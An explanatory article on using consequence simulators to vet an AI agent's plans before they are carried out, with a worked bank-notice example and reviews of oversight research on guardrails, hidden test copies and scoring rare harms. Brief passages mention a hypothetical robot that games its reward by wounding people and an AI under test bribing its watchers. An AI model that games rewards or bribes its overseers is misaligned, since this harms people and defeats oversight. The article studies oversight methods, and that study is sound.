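# Can consequence simulators be trusted to vet an AI agent's plans?

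## What consequence simulators are and why they might oversee an agent

A consequence simulator is a computer model that takes a situation and a proposed action and forecasts how people and institutions would respond. Social scientists have built models of this sort for decades, mostly to understand how a population behaves. A newer idea is to use them to check the plans of an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, before it carries them out. The agent proposes an action or a sequence of actions, the simulator forecasts what would follow, and the forecast helps determine whether the plan goes ahead.

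Suppose an AI agent handles customer messages for a bank that is about to move its savings accounts to a new computer system. The agent drafts a notice telling all 400,000 savers that transfers may be slow from Friday evening, so anyone who needs money over the weekend should move it beforehand. The notice is true, polite and lawful. A compliance officer or a second AI system checks it for false statements, leaked data and missing disclosures, and finds none.

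Suppose the agent sends the notice. A great many careful savers move some money on Thursday, the bank's app slows under the load, and somebody posts a picture of an error page next to the notice. People who had no use for their money that weekend now have a reason to move it, because others are moving theirs. The harm in this invented story comes from the readers' effect on one another, since each behaves sensibly and the notice would not have harmed any one of them alone. If the agent sends several such warnings a month, savers may also gradually stop opening them and miss the one about fraud.

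A reviewer who judges one message at a time is unlikely to catch either problem, because neither is in the message. A simulator is meant to expose such problems by comparing forecasts. Someone runs it with the notice, with the notice staggered over four days, and with no notice, and the difference between the forecasts is the estimated effect of the plan. A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it reaches. A two-day horizon might cover the rush of withdrawals but miss the unopened fraud warning. Someone then uses the forecasts to compute a score, a number or set of numbers that rates the plan. The score leads to a verdict, which is to pass the plan, block it, or refer it to a human. The most worrying error is a false clearance, in which the check passes a harmful plan.

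### Three kinds of simulator

The oldest kind is the agent-based model, in which many simulated persons follow written rules and interact. (Here "agents" means the simulated persons, not the AI agent under review.) *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) describes one of the best-known examples, which is small enough to run by hand. It has 70 simulated persons in a line, 35 stars and 35 zeros, in an order set by random digits. Each person's neighbourhood is the four nearest persons on either side. A person is content if at least four of those eight neighbours are of the same type, with an adjusted rule near the ends of the line.

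At the start, 26 of the 70 members are discontent. In order from left to right, each discontent member moves to the nearest point where half its neighbours would match it, squeezing in between two others. Each move changes both the neighbourhood the member leaves and the one it joins, so some content members become discontent, while some discontent members become content before their turn and stay put. After the first pass, eight members are newly discontent. Once they have taken their turns, everybody is content and the line stops changing.

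By then the line has sorted into six blocks, averaging twelve members each. Of the 70 members' neighbours, 81.5% are of the member's own kind, and 30 members have no neighbour of the other kind. Yet alternating stars and zeros would have satisfied everyone's rule. No member required more than half its neighbours to be of its own kind, and none anticipated what the others would do. Schelling got a similar result on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, where the order of the moves changed the particular map a great deal but its general character not very much. A simulator with this property could forecast that clusters will form but be useless for forecasting where they will form.

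Schelling also listed bank failures and market crashes among the collective results that reflect nobody's wishes, and a run by the savers would be another. A modeller could give each simulated saver a rule such as "withdraw if more than a tenth of the people you know have withdrawn", choose how many are worried at the outset based on the notice, and see whether the withdrawals die out or spread. Anyone can read such a rule and object to it. The model's weakness is that it cannot read the notice. A person has to estimate how much worry the wording would cause, and that guess may affect the result more than the rest of the simulation does.

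A language-model simulation avoids this difficulty. A large language model, trained on large quantities of text, generates either the behaviour of the simulated people or the chain of events itself. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) describes the second form. A language model starts from a piece of advice that an AI system has given and writes out chains of events that might follow, searching for an undesirable state of society. For each chain, it then identifies the groups of people affected and estimates the effect on each. The forecasts are then used to improve the original advice. Such a simulator can take the bank's notice word for word, and may well predict the error page and the screenshot without anyone having written a rule about them. But the events it predicts can be believable and still unlikely, and errors can build up over long chains. Partly for this reason, *Social World Models*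 (2025) limits the lookahead to one step. One language model predicts the next social state, including how others might take the action, and another uses that prediction to revise the action.

The third kind is a model trained specifically to predict how other parties might respond and how likely each response is. In *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) built one with about four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. To make its training data, they saved an interaction at a decision point, took the same action from that point 50 times, and recorded how the other parties replied each time. They then grouped similar replies and noted how often each group occurred and the average outcome that followed. The trained model predicts these groups, frequencies and outcomes for a new action in a single pass, without the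 50 repetitions.

Their example is a seller choosing between two prices. If the simulator returns only the most likely reply, it returns "accept" for both $90 and $80, and the seller asks for $90. Adding probabilities reverses the choice, because a 60% chance of selling at $90 is worth $54 on average, while a 90% chance at $80 is worth $72. The bank also needs probabilities, because the most likely response to almost any notice is that nothing much happens, and the check is meant to catch the unlikely response. The replies in the training data came from other language models playing the other parties, so the probabilities measure how often language models give each reply, and people may not reply in the same proportions.

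### How the idea reached AI oversight

The proposal to study an AI system in a simulated society goes back at least to 2012, when Hibbard's *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* described a way to do it in two stages. First, a program watches people and physical objects for a time, without acting on them, and works out the most probable model to explain what it saw. Designers then run a proposed AI system inside that model many times, because the model is probabilistic, and look through the finished runs much as meteorologists browse a set of weather forecasts. They could also compute figures such as the future health or wealth of the simulated population.

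Hibbard's simulations show the future that the AI system would bring about if the learned model were right, so a designer can discover that a harmless-looking goal would lead to a terrible outcome. Hibbard did not require the predictions to be accurate. That standard is sensible for exposing a bad goal but too low for clearing a plan, because a learned model that is wrong about savers could show a calm weekend after any notice. Hibbard also worried that the system under test might try to bribe the people watching it, so he gave it no goals beyond the end of the simulation and let nobody view the simulation until it had finished.

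In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) imagines a company whose AI system talks to all its customers every day and learns a model of society. The model is detailed enough to predict which ideas will spread, but too large for any human to follow. A simulator good enough to forecast what the savers will do might also be too large to follow. Its overseers could not check it by reading it, so they would have to rely on its record of past predictions.

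Robotics produced a small-scale working version first. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot with a "consequence engine", which simulates the robot, its surroundings and anyone else moving nearby. Every half second, the engine tried out about 30 possible next actions, each for ten seconds of simulated time, and rated the danger to the robot and anyone nearby. In the paper's example, 0 means safe, 4 a low-speed collision and 10 a fall into a hole. If a human is walking towards the hole, standing still scores 0 for the robot and 10 for the human, while steering into the human's path scores 4 for both. If all actions are equally safe for the human, the robot chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for the human, which in this example is steering into the human's path.

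They tested it with a virtual hole on the floor and a second robot standing in for the human. Alone, the first robot avoided the hole every time. When one stand-in headed for the hole, the robot diverted and intercepted it every time. They then added a second stand-in, so that both were in danger at about the same moment. In 33 runs of this trial, the robot saved one stand-in in 16 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14 (Winfield, 2014, *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post that shares the paper's title). The robot had time to save one, but because its engine started afresh every half second, it would set off towards one stand-in, turn towards the other, and reach neither.

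The 14 failures are the most instructive part of the experiment for anyone who wants to vet plans, because the forecasts were good enough but the step from forecast to action failed. The successes are weaker evidence than they might seem. The experimenters had entered the hole's position by hand, and the stand-in "human" followed only two instructions, go straight and avoid obstacles, which made its behavior simpler than that of any bank's customers.

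In *The “big red button” is too late* (2018), Arnold and Scheutz extended the use of simulation to overseeing AI systems in general. They argued that an emergency stop comes into play only after a system has begun to misbehave. They proposed an "ethical core", a software layer beneath the AI system and out of its reach. From time to time, the core copies the system, connects the copy to a simulated world, and gives it a situation with a known right answer. The original keeps working, with no sign that a test is under way. If the copy fails, the core shuts both down. One example is a rescue robot that earns credit for each wounded person it reports and has learned to wound healthy people. A simulated rescue would reveal this behavior before the robot encountered a real victim.

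The scheme examines how the system would behave, not how society would respond. Arnold and Scheutz acknowledged that they had no way yet to judge when an action would do harm in the long run. Their example was a way of sharing out resources that looks fair on a small scale but leads to dire shortages if it continues, and the bank's notice raises the same problem.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One of its uses would be as a guardrail that checks the forecast effects of actions proposed by agents that do have goals. Given a proposed action, it would first list the plausible readings of a safety rule. "Do not cause customers financial harm" might cover only losses the bank inflicts, or also losses that customers inflict on each other in a rush.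 It would then estimate the probability that the action breaks at least one plausible reading, and reject the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Unclear or high-risk cases can go to a human. In the short term, they would adapt existing language models. Later, they would train a new system from scratch that considers many competing theories of the world and weights each by the evidence, so that the estimate reflects its uncertainty.

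This is a research plan, and its hardest requirement is modelling people. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, points out that a guardrail of this kind needs a model of the human social world as well as of physics, and that theories of society have vague limits and seldom predict much. A system that accurately reflects this uncertainty will return broad ranges of outcomes, and Worden expects it to be more conservative about what it lets through. But if the estimated chance of a run on the bank is 5% for every notice the agent could write, including the fraud warning, then a threshold below 5% blocks them all and a threshold above it passes them all. The check then can't distinguish between plans, even if 5% is a fair summary of what anybody knows.

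### Deciding, advising and searching

These proposals give the simulator quite different amounts of power. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of models that predict the results of an agent's actions in text, sorts their uses by whether the model generates futures from which the agent picks an action or screens and rewrites actions already proposed. For oversight, it is more useful to sort them by who makes the final decision.

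A simulator can decide alone, with its score determining whether a plan is approved and no human reviewing it. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues works this way when a case is clear enough not to go to a human. The robot's engine had a similar but narrower role. In a blog post, Winfield (2014) compared it to a governor that inhibits bad actions and lets the robot's ordinary controller choose among the rest. When the simulator decides alone, each of its mistakes either clears a plan that should have been blocked or blocks one that should have been cleared, and no human is in a position to notice.

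A simulator can also advise, giving its forecast to a person or system that makes the choice and may overrule it. In the work of Pham and colleagues, the acting model sees the predicted replies with their probabilities and makes the final selection. By then, however, a filter has removed the candidate actions with the worst predicted consequences, so the simulator has already made part of the decision.

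A simulator can also be used to search for ways the plan could go wrong. Hibbard's designers do this when they look through simulated futures for trouble, and so does the language model that writes event chains to find a bad ending. This use requires much less accuracy. If the bank's app fails on Thursday in one simulated run, that is enough reason to ask the engineers how much load the app can take, and their answer doesn't depend on the simulator. But finding no problems proves little, because a simulator that doesn't model screenshots will never produce a run in which one spreads.

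How accurate a simulator must be therefore depends on its job, and discussing its accuracy requires three technical terms. Calibration means choosing a simulator's parameters so that its output matches observed data, as when a modeller adjusts the savers' withdrawal threshold until the model reproduces last year's withdrawals. (Forecasters also use "calibration" to mean that probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 20% chance happen a fifth of the time. "Well-calibrated probabilities" is a clearer name for this.) Validation means testing whether a simulator is accurate enough for a stated use, on evidence that nobody used to build it. Believable output is not enough for validation, and *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) asks researchers to test whether simulations get the mechanism right and whether they reliably show what would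 have happened under a different action.

Equifinality means that several different models or parameter sets reproduce the same observations about equally well. Schelling warned in 1971 that a pattern of segregation usually does not reveal the motives of the people in it, since mild preferences can produce the same pattern as strong ones. The bank has this problem with its own records. A burst of withdrawals last spring might have come from alarm that spread between savers, or from a rival's better interest rate that each saver noticed separately. A model of either kind can match the daily totals, but one forecasts a rush after the new notice and the other forecasts a quiet weekend.

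## Turning a proposed plan into a score

Scoring a plan takes four steps. Somebody states the plan, lists the outcomes that count, runs the simulator enough times to see what might happen, and combines the results into a score. Only the third step is forecasting, and a poor choice in any of the others can let through a plan that should have been blocked, no matter how good the simulator is.

### Stating the plan and the number of copies

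The plan "Send this notice" is too vague to simulate. The bank's simulator needs the wording, the recipients, the sending time, what the agent will do when savers write back, and what would happen if the agent sent nothing. It also needs the number of copies of the agent that will do the same thing, which is easy to forget.

In a short talk, *AGI-Complete Evaluation*, Leibo (2024) gives the example of restaurants around Granary Square in London, which are hard to book. A diner might tell an AI assistant to reserve a table at every one of them and then keep whichever suits. The restaurants can cope if one diner does this, but if everybody's assistant does it, they start charging for cancellations or stop taking bookings by phone, and nobody can book in the old way any more. People could always have made a dozen reservations and cancelled most of them, but the tedium deterred them, and that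 kept the old booking convention in place.

Leibo calls this an "equilibrium selection risk". A convention that many people rely on may depend on the cost of some action, often without anyone having noticed, and a technology that makes the action cheap can tip everybody into a different arrangement. (The new arrangement may be better, so there is an opportunity here as well as a risk.)

A simulator that models one assistant on one evening will forecast a booked table and some mild annoyance, which is correct for one assistant. To catch the harm, the modeller has to simulate thousands of assistants and also let the simulated restaurants change their booking rules, which is harder. If those rules are fixed, the simulator will forecast many cancellations but won't forecast that restaurants respond by introducing a cancellation fee.

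Harm doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of copies of an agent, so a modeller can't always simulate one copy and multiply. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) provides an example. Fifty AI agents, all running on the same small GPT model, chose between two identical roads every day. Each road slowed as more agents took it, and an even split gave everyone a 60-minute journey. When a daily broadcast named the road that had been emptier the day before, journeys averaged 64 minutes. The experimenters then added one sentence warning that many drivers would see the same tip and might crowd that road. About 96% of the agents then kept to the busy road, and the average rose to 95 minutes, although any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

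The experimenters also varied how many agents in a group of 20 got the warning, while the rest saw only the previous day's travel times. The average journey took 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with 5, 69 with 10, 80 with 15, and 95 with all 20. Someone who tested the warning on only five agents would correctly conclude that it helps at that number, but would miss that it lengthens journeys when 15 or 20 are warned. Agents built on two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not settle on one road, so the exact times apply to only one model. Still, because the average fell and then rose steeply, the effect of warning many agents can't be estimated by multiplying the effect of warning a few.

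Whom the copies work for also matters. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving several users with a team in which each user had a separate agent, in settings where the users shared something such as a calendar or a budget. The teams did worse for the group in every setting, even when the agents could message one another. If four banks license the same agent and all four are moving their computer systems in the same month, the plan to simulate is four notices, sent by four agents that do not coordinate, to savers who may have accounts at more than one of the banks.

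### Listing the outcomes that count

A plan's score depends only on the facts about the simulated future that someone has chosen to measure. Pham and colleagues call these outcome measures. Theirs include revenue, whether a party reaches its goal, how much the other side trusts it afterwards, and whether a secret leaks. Their simulator forecasts each measure at up to two horizons, right after the other parties respond and at the end of the interaction. It keeps the measures separate for as long as possible so that a gain in revenue doesn't hide a loss of privacy.

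A simulator can forecast an outcome that has no effect on a plan's score. In the paper's bargaining environment, the simulator also forecasts whether the two sides reach a deal and whether the customer's needs are met, but both have a weight of zero, so payoff alone determines the selection. That is reasonable for a study of bargaining. But if a bank scored the notice only on how many people opened it, the withdrawals it forecast would not affect the score.

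An average over everybody can also hide a harm that falls on a few. In some of Ezaki and colleagues' mixed groups, 15 AI agents shared the roads with 5 people. The people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, and their journeys averaged 44 minutes, against 80 for the agents. The group average of about 71 minutes hides this difference. Ezaki and colleagues recommend reporting who is left worse off. For the bank, this would mean reporting results separately for savers who cannot use the app and have to queue at a branch.

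The next step is to measure each outcome in each simulated future. A program can add up a payoff, but trust and harm require judgement, usually from another language model. Pham and colleagues compared their model's ratings with those of one team member, who rated 400 transcripts by hand, and found partial agreement, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.76 depending on the environment.

These judges can also be sensitive to how a rule is worded. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case where an AI agent had republished public-health material and the correct label was "safe". A judge built on a DeepSeek model returned "safe" all three times. When the experimenters replaced some words of the safety policy with synonyms and changed nothing else, it returned "unsafe". A bank's lawyers could therefore change the judge's scores unintentionally by tidying up the wording of a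 policy.

### Sampling futures and averaging them

Pham and colleagues give the clearest account of how to turn many simulated futures into one number. They sorted the 50 recorded replies to each action first by what the party did, so acceptances and counteroffers were never grouped together, and then by similarity of wording. They kept one real reply as an example from each of the largest groups, or response clusters. They put the replies outside these clusters into a leftover group that has a probability and average outcomes but no text.

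A cluster's probability *p* is its share of the 50 replies, so a cluster of 15 replies has a probability of 0.30. Its conditional mean *μ* is the average outcome over those 15 futures. The expected value of an action *a* on measure *j* at horizon *h* is then

$$\hat{v}_{j,h}(a) = \sum_{k} p_k \, \mu_{k,j,h}$$

where the sum runs over all the clusters, including the leftover bucket. For the seller choosing between two prices, with one cluster for "accept" and one for "refuse", the sum is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 0 = 54 dollars for the 90-dollar offer and 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72 dollars for the 80-dollar offer.

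The acting model proposes up to four actions, the trained simulator forecasts the clusters for each, and two filters narrow the list. The first uses measures that someone has marked as constraints, such as privacy violations. It removes any action whose predicted score on them is more than 0.02 worse than the best on the list. The second removes any action if another is at least as good on every weighted measure and better on at least one. The acting model then receives the expected values and the two most likely replies for each action, and picks from the actions that remain.

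They tested the method in five environments: bargaining, open-ended role-play, scenes adapted from film and television scripts, mediation, and the sharing of private information. The last two were absent from the training data, and the language models playing the other parties were new in all five. The method had the best average on 13 of 15 measures. In the bargaining environment, customers' average utility was about 273 with the method, compared with 256 when the simulator averaged 30 separately generated futures per action, and 180 when the acting model had no forecasts. The method of *Social World Models*, which predicts a single next state, reached 188.

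One ablation (an experiment that removes a single component) supports keeping several futures. When the simulator kept only the most likely reply and treated it as certain, customer utility fell from 273 to 244, and the main measure also fell in the other four environments. In the role-play environment, predicting the clusters in one pass took about a sixteenth of the text that 30 separate futures required.

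The 15 measures overlap, so being best on 13 of them is less impressive than it sounds. One measure is calculated from four of the others, so a method that wins on those four tends to win on the fifth too. In a separate comparison with the 30-futures method, over 300 matched pairs of interactions per environment, the gain appeared again in four environments and was inconclusive in mediation.

Other limits matter more for vetting. Every party in training and testing was a language model, and nobody has tested the forecasts on people. Pham and colleagues did not test whether the simulator's probabilities are well calibrated. The forecasts of final outcomes also assume that the acting model gets no more forecasts after the current move, but in use it gets new ones every turn.

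They also state that the filters "are not safety mechanisms". The constraint filter compares each action with the least harmful one on the list, so that one always survives. If the bank's agent drafts four notices and every one would start a run, the filter keeps the notice that would start the smallest run. If the simulator's output is unreadable for all four, the system allows all four and logs the fact. These are sensible defaults for keeping an experiment going, but a check on a real agent needs an absolute limit, doing nothing as a candidate action, and a rule that a missing forecast blocks the plan or sends it to a human.

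### Searching a graph of events

*Beyond Reactive Safety* takes a looser approach to advice released into society, which, unlike the seller's problem, has neither a small set of possible replies nor a clear payoff. A language model builds a graph of possible events one level at a time, with the advice as its root. It labels each event with a likelihood and a severity (each low, medium or high) and a time frame (days, months or years). The search ends at a preset depth, or earlier if every event on a level has a low likelihood. The system then ranks the events by likelihood and severity, and uses only the top few to criticise the advice on behalf of the affected groups and revise it.

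The output is a set of labels and some paragraphs of criticism, which may be enough to improve advice but are hard to turn into a score. "Medium" can't be multiplied by "high", and two plans that each lead to one unlikely disaster look the same even if one disaster is a hundred times more likely than the other. Labels also don't show how quickly a chain of events becomes improbable. If "high" means a 70% chance given everything before it, a chain of four "high" events has a probability of 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The paper lists the missing treatment of uncertainty as a limitation. The stopping rule is another concern for a bank. The search ends once everything ahead looks unlikely, so it could miss a bank run, which looks unlikely until shortly before it starts.

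To test the method, the researchers built a set of 100 prompts about indirect harm. These are requests that contain nothing openly harmful but whose answers could hurt someone who acted on them, in areas such as education, work and relationships. A Claude model wrote the prompts, and human annotators checked and labelled them. The event-graph method beat the baselines by more than 20% at identifying harmful prompts. But none of the harms in the set had happened to anyone, and the annotators worked partly from a list of long-term consequences that a language model had drafted for each prompt. The labels were therefore produced in much the same way as the method's predictions, and a high score shows that the two agree about which harms are imaginable.

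The researchers also used three existing safety benchmarks, on which GPT-4o picked the better answer in each pair. With a 13-billion-parameter model, the revised answers beat those from a multi-model debate method in 92% of comparisons on one benchmark, 76% on another and 54% on the third. Many of the third benchmark's prompts hide a harmful request in a long story.

How reliable these wins are depends on the judge. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed 11 language-model judges two copies of the same answer, one with an apology and a refusal added at the start, which the rest of the answer ignored. The correct verdict was a tie. With GPT-4o as the judge, the copy with the apology won 83 percentage points more often than it lost. When the two answers came from different models, which is closer to ordinary use, adding the apology shifted GPT-4o's results by 13 points.

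The revised answers printed in *Beyond Reactive Safety* are full of earnest warnings, and some of their wins may come from this tone rather than from safer advice. In one failure the paper reports, a user asked how long a cousin should wait in the car during a convenience-store robbery. The simulator forecast sensible consequences, and the revised answer urged the user to reconsider, but still advised keeping the cousin's wait as short as possible.

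The researchers also sorted the errors they found in the simulated chains. They classed 71.6% as causal, meaning that one event would not bring about the next, 16.2% as logical, 5.4% as errors of timing, 1.4% as factual and 5.4% as other kinds. These figures are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often a chain is wrong. The most common errors are in the causal links, which vetting depends on most. The bank wants to know what the notice would cause. If the events in a chain are believable but the links between them are faulty, the notice will appear to cause things that would have happened anyway, or some of its real effects will be attributed to something else.

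### The Volkswagen case

*Beyond Reactive Safety* offers evidence from one historical case, in which Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut emissions only while they ran. The researchers wrote a prompt in which the head of an automotive engineering team asks for help designing such software. They left out the year and all names so that the model could not simply recall the outcome. Without the simulator, the model explained how to do it. The simulated events included an official investigation and a public outcry, and the model's revised answer advised against the idea. The paper takes this as a sign that the simulator can capture real outcomes.

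It is weak evidence of foresight because the language model that generated the events was trained on text produced long after the scandal, and a plan to detect emissions tests and behave differently during them identifies the company about as clearly as its name would. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) measured how well masking works on business news. Commercial models shown a masked story and four candidate companies picked the right one in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with 28% for guessing without reading the story. The paper notes that a model can recognise a company without remembering what happened to it next. But *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models reproduced past economic figures almost exactly, and neither masking nor instructions to respect the historical date prevented this.

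Even a model that remembered nothing about the case could have guessed the outcome, because the prompt describes cheating a regulator, and most adults would guess that an investigation and an outcry might follow. The test also used only one case, chosen by people who knew how it ended. It included no plan that looked alarming but turned out fine, so a simulator that forecast a scandal for every plan would also have passed.

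### How rare harms disappear

Suppose the bank's simulator sorts the responses to the notice into three clusters. The first has a probability of 90% and leaves about 100 savers unable to reach their money for a day. The second has a probability of 8% and affects 2,000 savers, and the third, a run on the bank, has a probability of 2% and affects 60,000. The expected number of savers affected is 0.90 × 100 + 0.08 × 2,000 + 0.02 × 60,000 = 1,450. The run accounts for 1,200 of these, or 83% of the total. If the simulator misses the run, its forecast falls to about 250 savers.

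A simulator's runs can easily miss a rare harm. If the harm has probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the chance that it never appears in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A harm with a probability of 1% therefore has about a 60% chance of never appearing in 50 runs (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). The modeller needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

| True probability of the harm | Chance that 50 runs never show it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
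|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 60.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 29,956 |

If 50 runs contain no harm, the true probability of harm could still be as high as 5.8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even if the harm appears once, 50 runs are too few to estimate a small probability accurately. Every estimate is a multiple of 2%, so an outcome with a 1% probability will be estimated at either zero or at least 2%.

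A rare harm can also get lost after sampling, when the simulated replies are grouped into clusters. In the system that Pham and colleagues built, a reply that appears once in 50 runs will often be too rare to form its own cluster and will end up in the leftover bucket. Its outcome still counts towards the bucket's average, but the acting model receives no description of it, only a line giving the probability of "other responses". Anyone who adapts the method for vetting should probably print the worst future in full, however rare it was.

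All of this is more pressing when many copies of an agent are in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study the gap between a small test and a large deployment in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. If uses of a system fail independently, and use *i* has probability *pᵢ* of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure is one minus the product of all the terms (1 − *pᵢ*). Suppose the agent sends 200 notices a year across all the banks that license it, each with a 1% chance of going wrong. A modeller who scores each notice separately will rate every one 99% safe, although the chance of at least one failure that year is 87%.

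More runs are the obvious remedy. A simple agent-based model may need very little compute for 30,000 runs, but that many may be impractical for a language-model simulation. Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it deliberately makes the rare event more common, then corrects the estimate for that change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer. The researchers altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the copy, and weighted each answer by how likely the original was to produce it relative to the copy. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

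Those samples are answers from a language model, whose probabilities a program can read directly. No one can read a society's probabilities, but a modeller can do something similar with an agent-based model because its random choices are written down. Suppose that a rumour about the bank is already going round in 1% of the simulated weekends. The modeller forces the rumour into half of the runs, then weights each rumour run by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each quiet run by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. In 25 of 50 runs, the modeller can now see how the notice affects nervous savers, where plain sampling would most likely have produced one such run or none. The weights are only as accurate as the 1% estimate, and the method can't account for a danger that nobody thought to put into the model.

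Jones and colleagues extrapolate instead. They measure how likely each of several hundred prompts is to draw out a bad answer, track how fast the highest probability grows as they add prompts, and extend that trend. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That margin is wide for a verdict, but the forecasts are much more informative than the estimate of zero that a small test would have given.

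### Combining the measures

By this stage the modeller has several futures, with several measures in each, and has to combine them. The usual way is a weighted sum, in which enough revenue can make up for a leaked secret. A constraint prevents such trades by rejecting any plan that breaks it. A geometric mean, which multiplies *n* measures and takes the *n*th root, falls between the two. A zero on any measure makes the whole score zero, but otherwise a gain on one measure can still offset a loss on another.

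Unless the score is a plain weighted sum, it can depend on whether the modeller averages the simulated futures before or after scoring them. Suppose the bank's app fails when the load exceeds 100% of its capacity. In nine simulated futures out of ten, the notice produces a load of 60%, and in the tenth it produces 200%. If the modeller averages the loads first, the result is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 200 = 74%, which is below the limit, so the plan passes. If the modeller first checks whether the app fails in each future and then averages the results, the same forecasts give a 10% chance of failure.

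Pham and colleagues work through a case with two measures, each scored from 0 to 1: whether the acting model shares facts with the right people, and whether it asks for the facts it lacks. Action A scores 1.0 and 0.2 in half of its futures, and 0.2 and 1.0 in the other half. Action B scores 0.8 and 0.4 in half, and 0.4 and 0.8 in the other half. The utility is the geometric mean of these two measures and two others, which are 1.0 throughout. Both actions average 0.6 on each of the first two measures, so averaging the measures first gives both a utility of 0.775. Computing the utility in each future and then averaging gives 0.669 for A and 0.752 for B. B's utility is higher because neither of its measures ever falls as low as A's 0.2.

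In their experiments, the second order raised the combined score for handling private information from 0.2371 to 0.2462 and lowered the rate of serious privacy violations. With 30 separately sampled futures, it also raised the combined score, but violations rose very slightly. Their filters still average first, so a filter can discard the plan that would have won under the second order. The experiments did not measure how often this happens.

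A more mundane version of the problem arises when parts of a system calculate the same measure differently. *Metric Aggregation Divergence* (Zhang, Nie and Zhao, 2026) examines software that uses an agent-based model to search for good policies. One part of the software proposes policies, another picks the best one, and a third calculates how certain the result is. If different people wrote these parts, one may use the measure's average over a run while another uses its value at the last step. Each part still looks correct when somebody inspects it on its own.

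In a small ecological model, this kind of mismatch led to the wrong winner in 83% of 300 searches. Zhang and colleagues then rebuilt the structure of a published toolbox for choosing epidemic policies. Its stages calculate and combine costs differently, and the first and last stages disagreed about the best policy in 64.2% of 500 searches. Running more simulations would not have helped much, because the gap between the two calculations mattered about four times as much as random noise. The mismatch is harmless when both calculations rank the policies almost identically. In one setting, with a correlation of 0.991 between the two rankings, the winner never changed.

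They propose writing the calculation once and using it in every part of the system. For the bank, the agent that drafts the notice, the check that scores it and the report to the compliance officer would all share one function. This guarantees consistency, but the function can still be the wrong one. Suppose that sending the notice to everyone at once on Thursday loads the app to 130%, 60%, 50% and 40% of its capacity over four days, and that staggering it gives 80% on each day. Sending it all at once has the lower average load (70% against 80%) and the lower load on the last day (40% against 80%). Only the peak load shows that this plan would make the app fail on Thursday.

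## Fitting the simulator to data

The load on the bank's app depends on how many savers move money on Thursday. Any forecast of that depends on the simulator's parameters, such as how many withdrawals a saver has to hear about before making one. The modeller can copy some parameters from the bank's records, including how many savers it has, how old they are and which of them use the app. Platt (2019), in *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods*, points to a model of the UK housing market that takes many of its values directly from data in this way. But no record shows how readily a saver reacts to other people's withdrawals, so the modeller has to infer that by calibration, from what savers did as a group.

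### From records to parameter values

Suppose the bank wants to fit two unknown numbers to last spring's burst of withdrawals: the share of savers who were worried at the start, and the withdrawal threshold. The modeller first chooses which observed quantities the simulator should reproduce, such as the number of withdrawals on Thursday and on Friday. The modeller then chooses a distance, which is a formula for how far the simulated days are from the real ones. Shoukat and Moghadas (2020), in *Agent-Based Modelling*, give the squared difference as a common choice. It penalises large misses much more heavily than small ones.

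If the records show 2,000 withdrawals on Thursday and 5,000 on Friday, and one pair of values produces 2,300 and 4,600, the distance is 300² + 400² = 250,000. Another pair produces 2,000 and 4,400, for a distance of 0² + 600² = 360,000, so it fits worse. A modeller who had matched only Thursday's figure would have preferred it. (These figures are averages over several runs, because the simulator's output varies by chance.)

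The modeller then tries many pairs and keeps the one with the smallest distance. This method is called simulated minimum distance, and it was the most popular approach when Platt compared the options. In symbols, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; d\big(\text{data}, \text{simulation}(\theta)\big)$$

where *θ* stands for the parameter values and *d* for the distance. There is usually no formula to show which direction improves the fit, so the search relies on trial and error. A genetic algorithm, for example, keeps the better candidates, mixes their values and adds small random changes.

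Simulated minimum distance returns a single set of values and doesn't show how many others would fit nearly as well. The result also depends heavily on which distance is used. Platt generated data with known parameter values and checked how closely each method recovered them. One distance compares the patterns of rises and falls in two series. With that distance, a constant whose true value was 0 was estimated at 1, the top of the permitted range, because adding the same amount to every point barely changes the pattern. For the same reason, a bank using this distance might not notice that its simulator produced 2,000 extra withdrawals every day.

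Bayesian estimation returns a probability distribution over the values. The modeller begins with a prior, a distribution that expresses what seems plausible before seeing the data, and updates it by Bayes' theorem:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the likelihood, the probability that the simulator would produce the real data if *θ* were correct. Platt found that Bayesian estimates were consistently closer to the truth. In a test with two unknown values, their error was 0.046, compared with 0.070 for the best minimum-distance method. He still concluded that calibration methods needed more work before anyone could definitively calibrate a large model.

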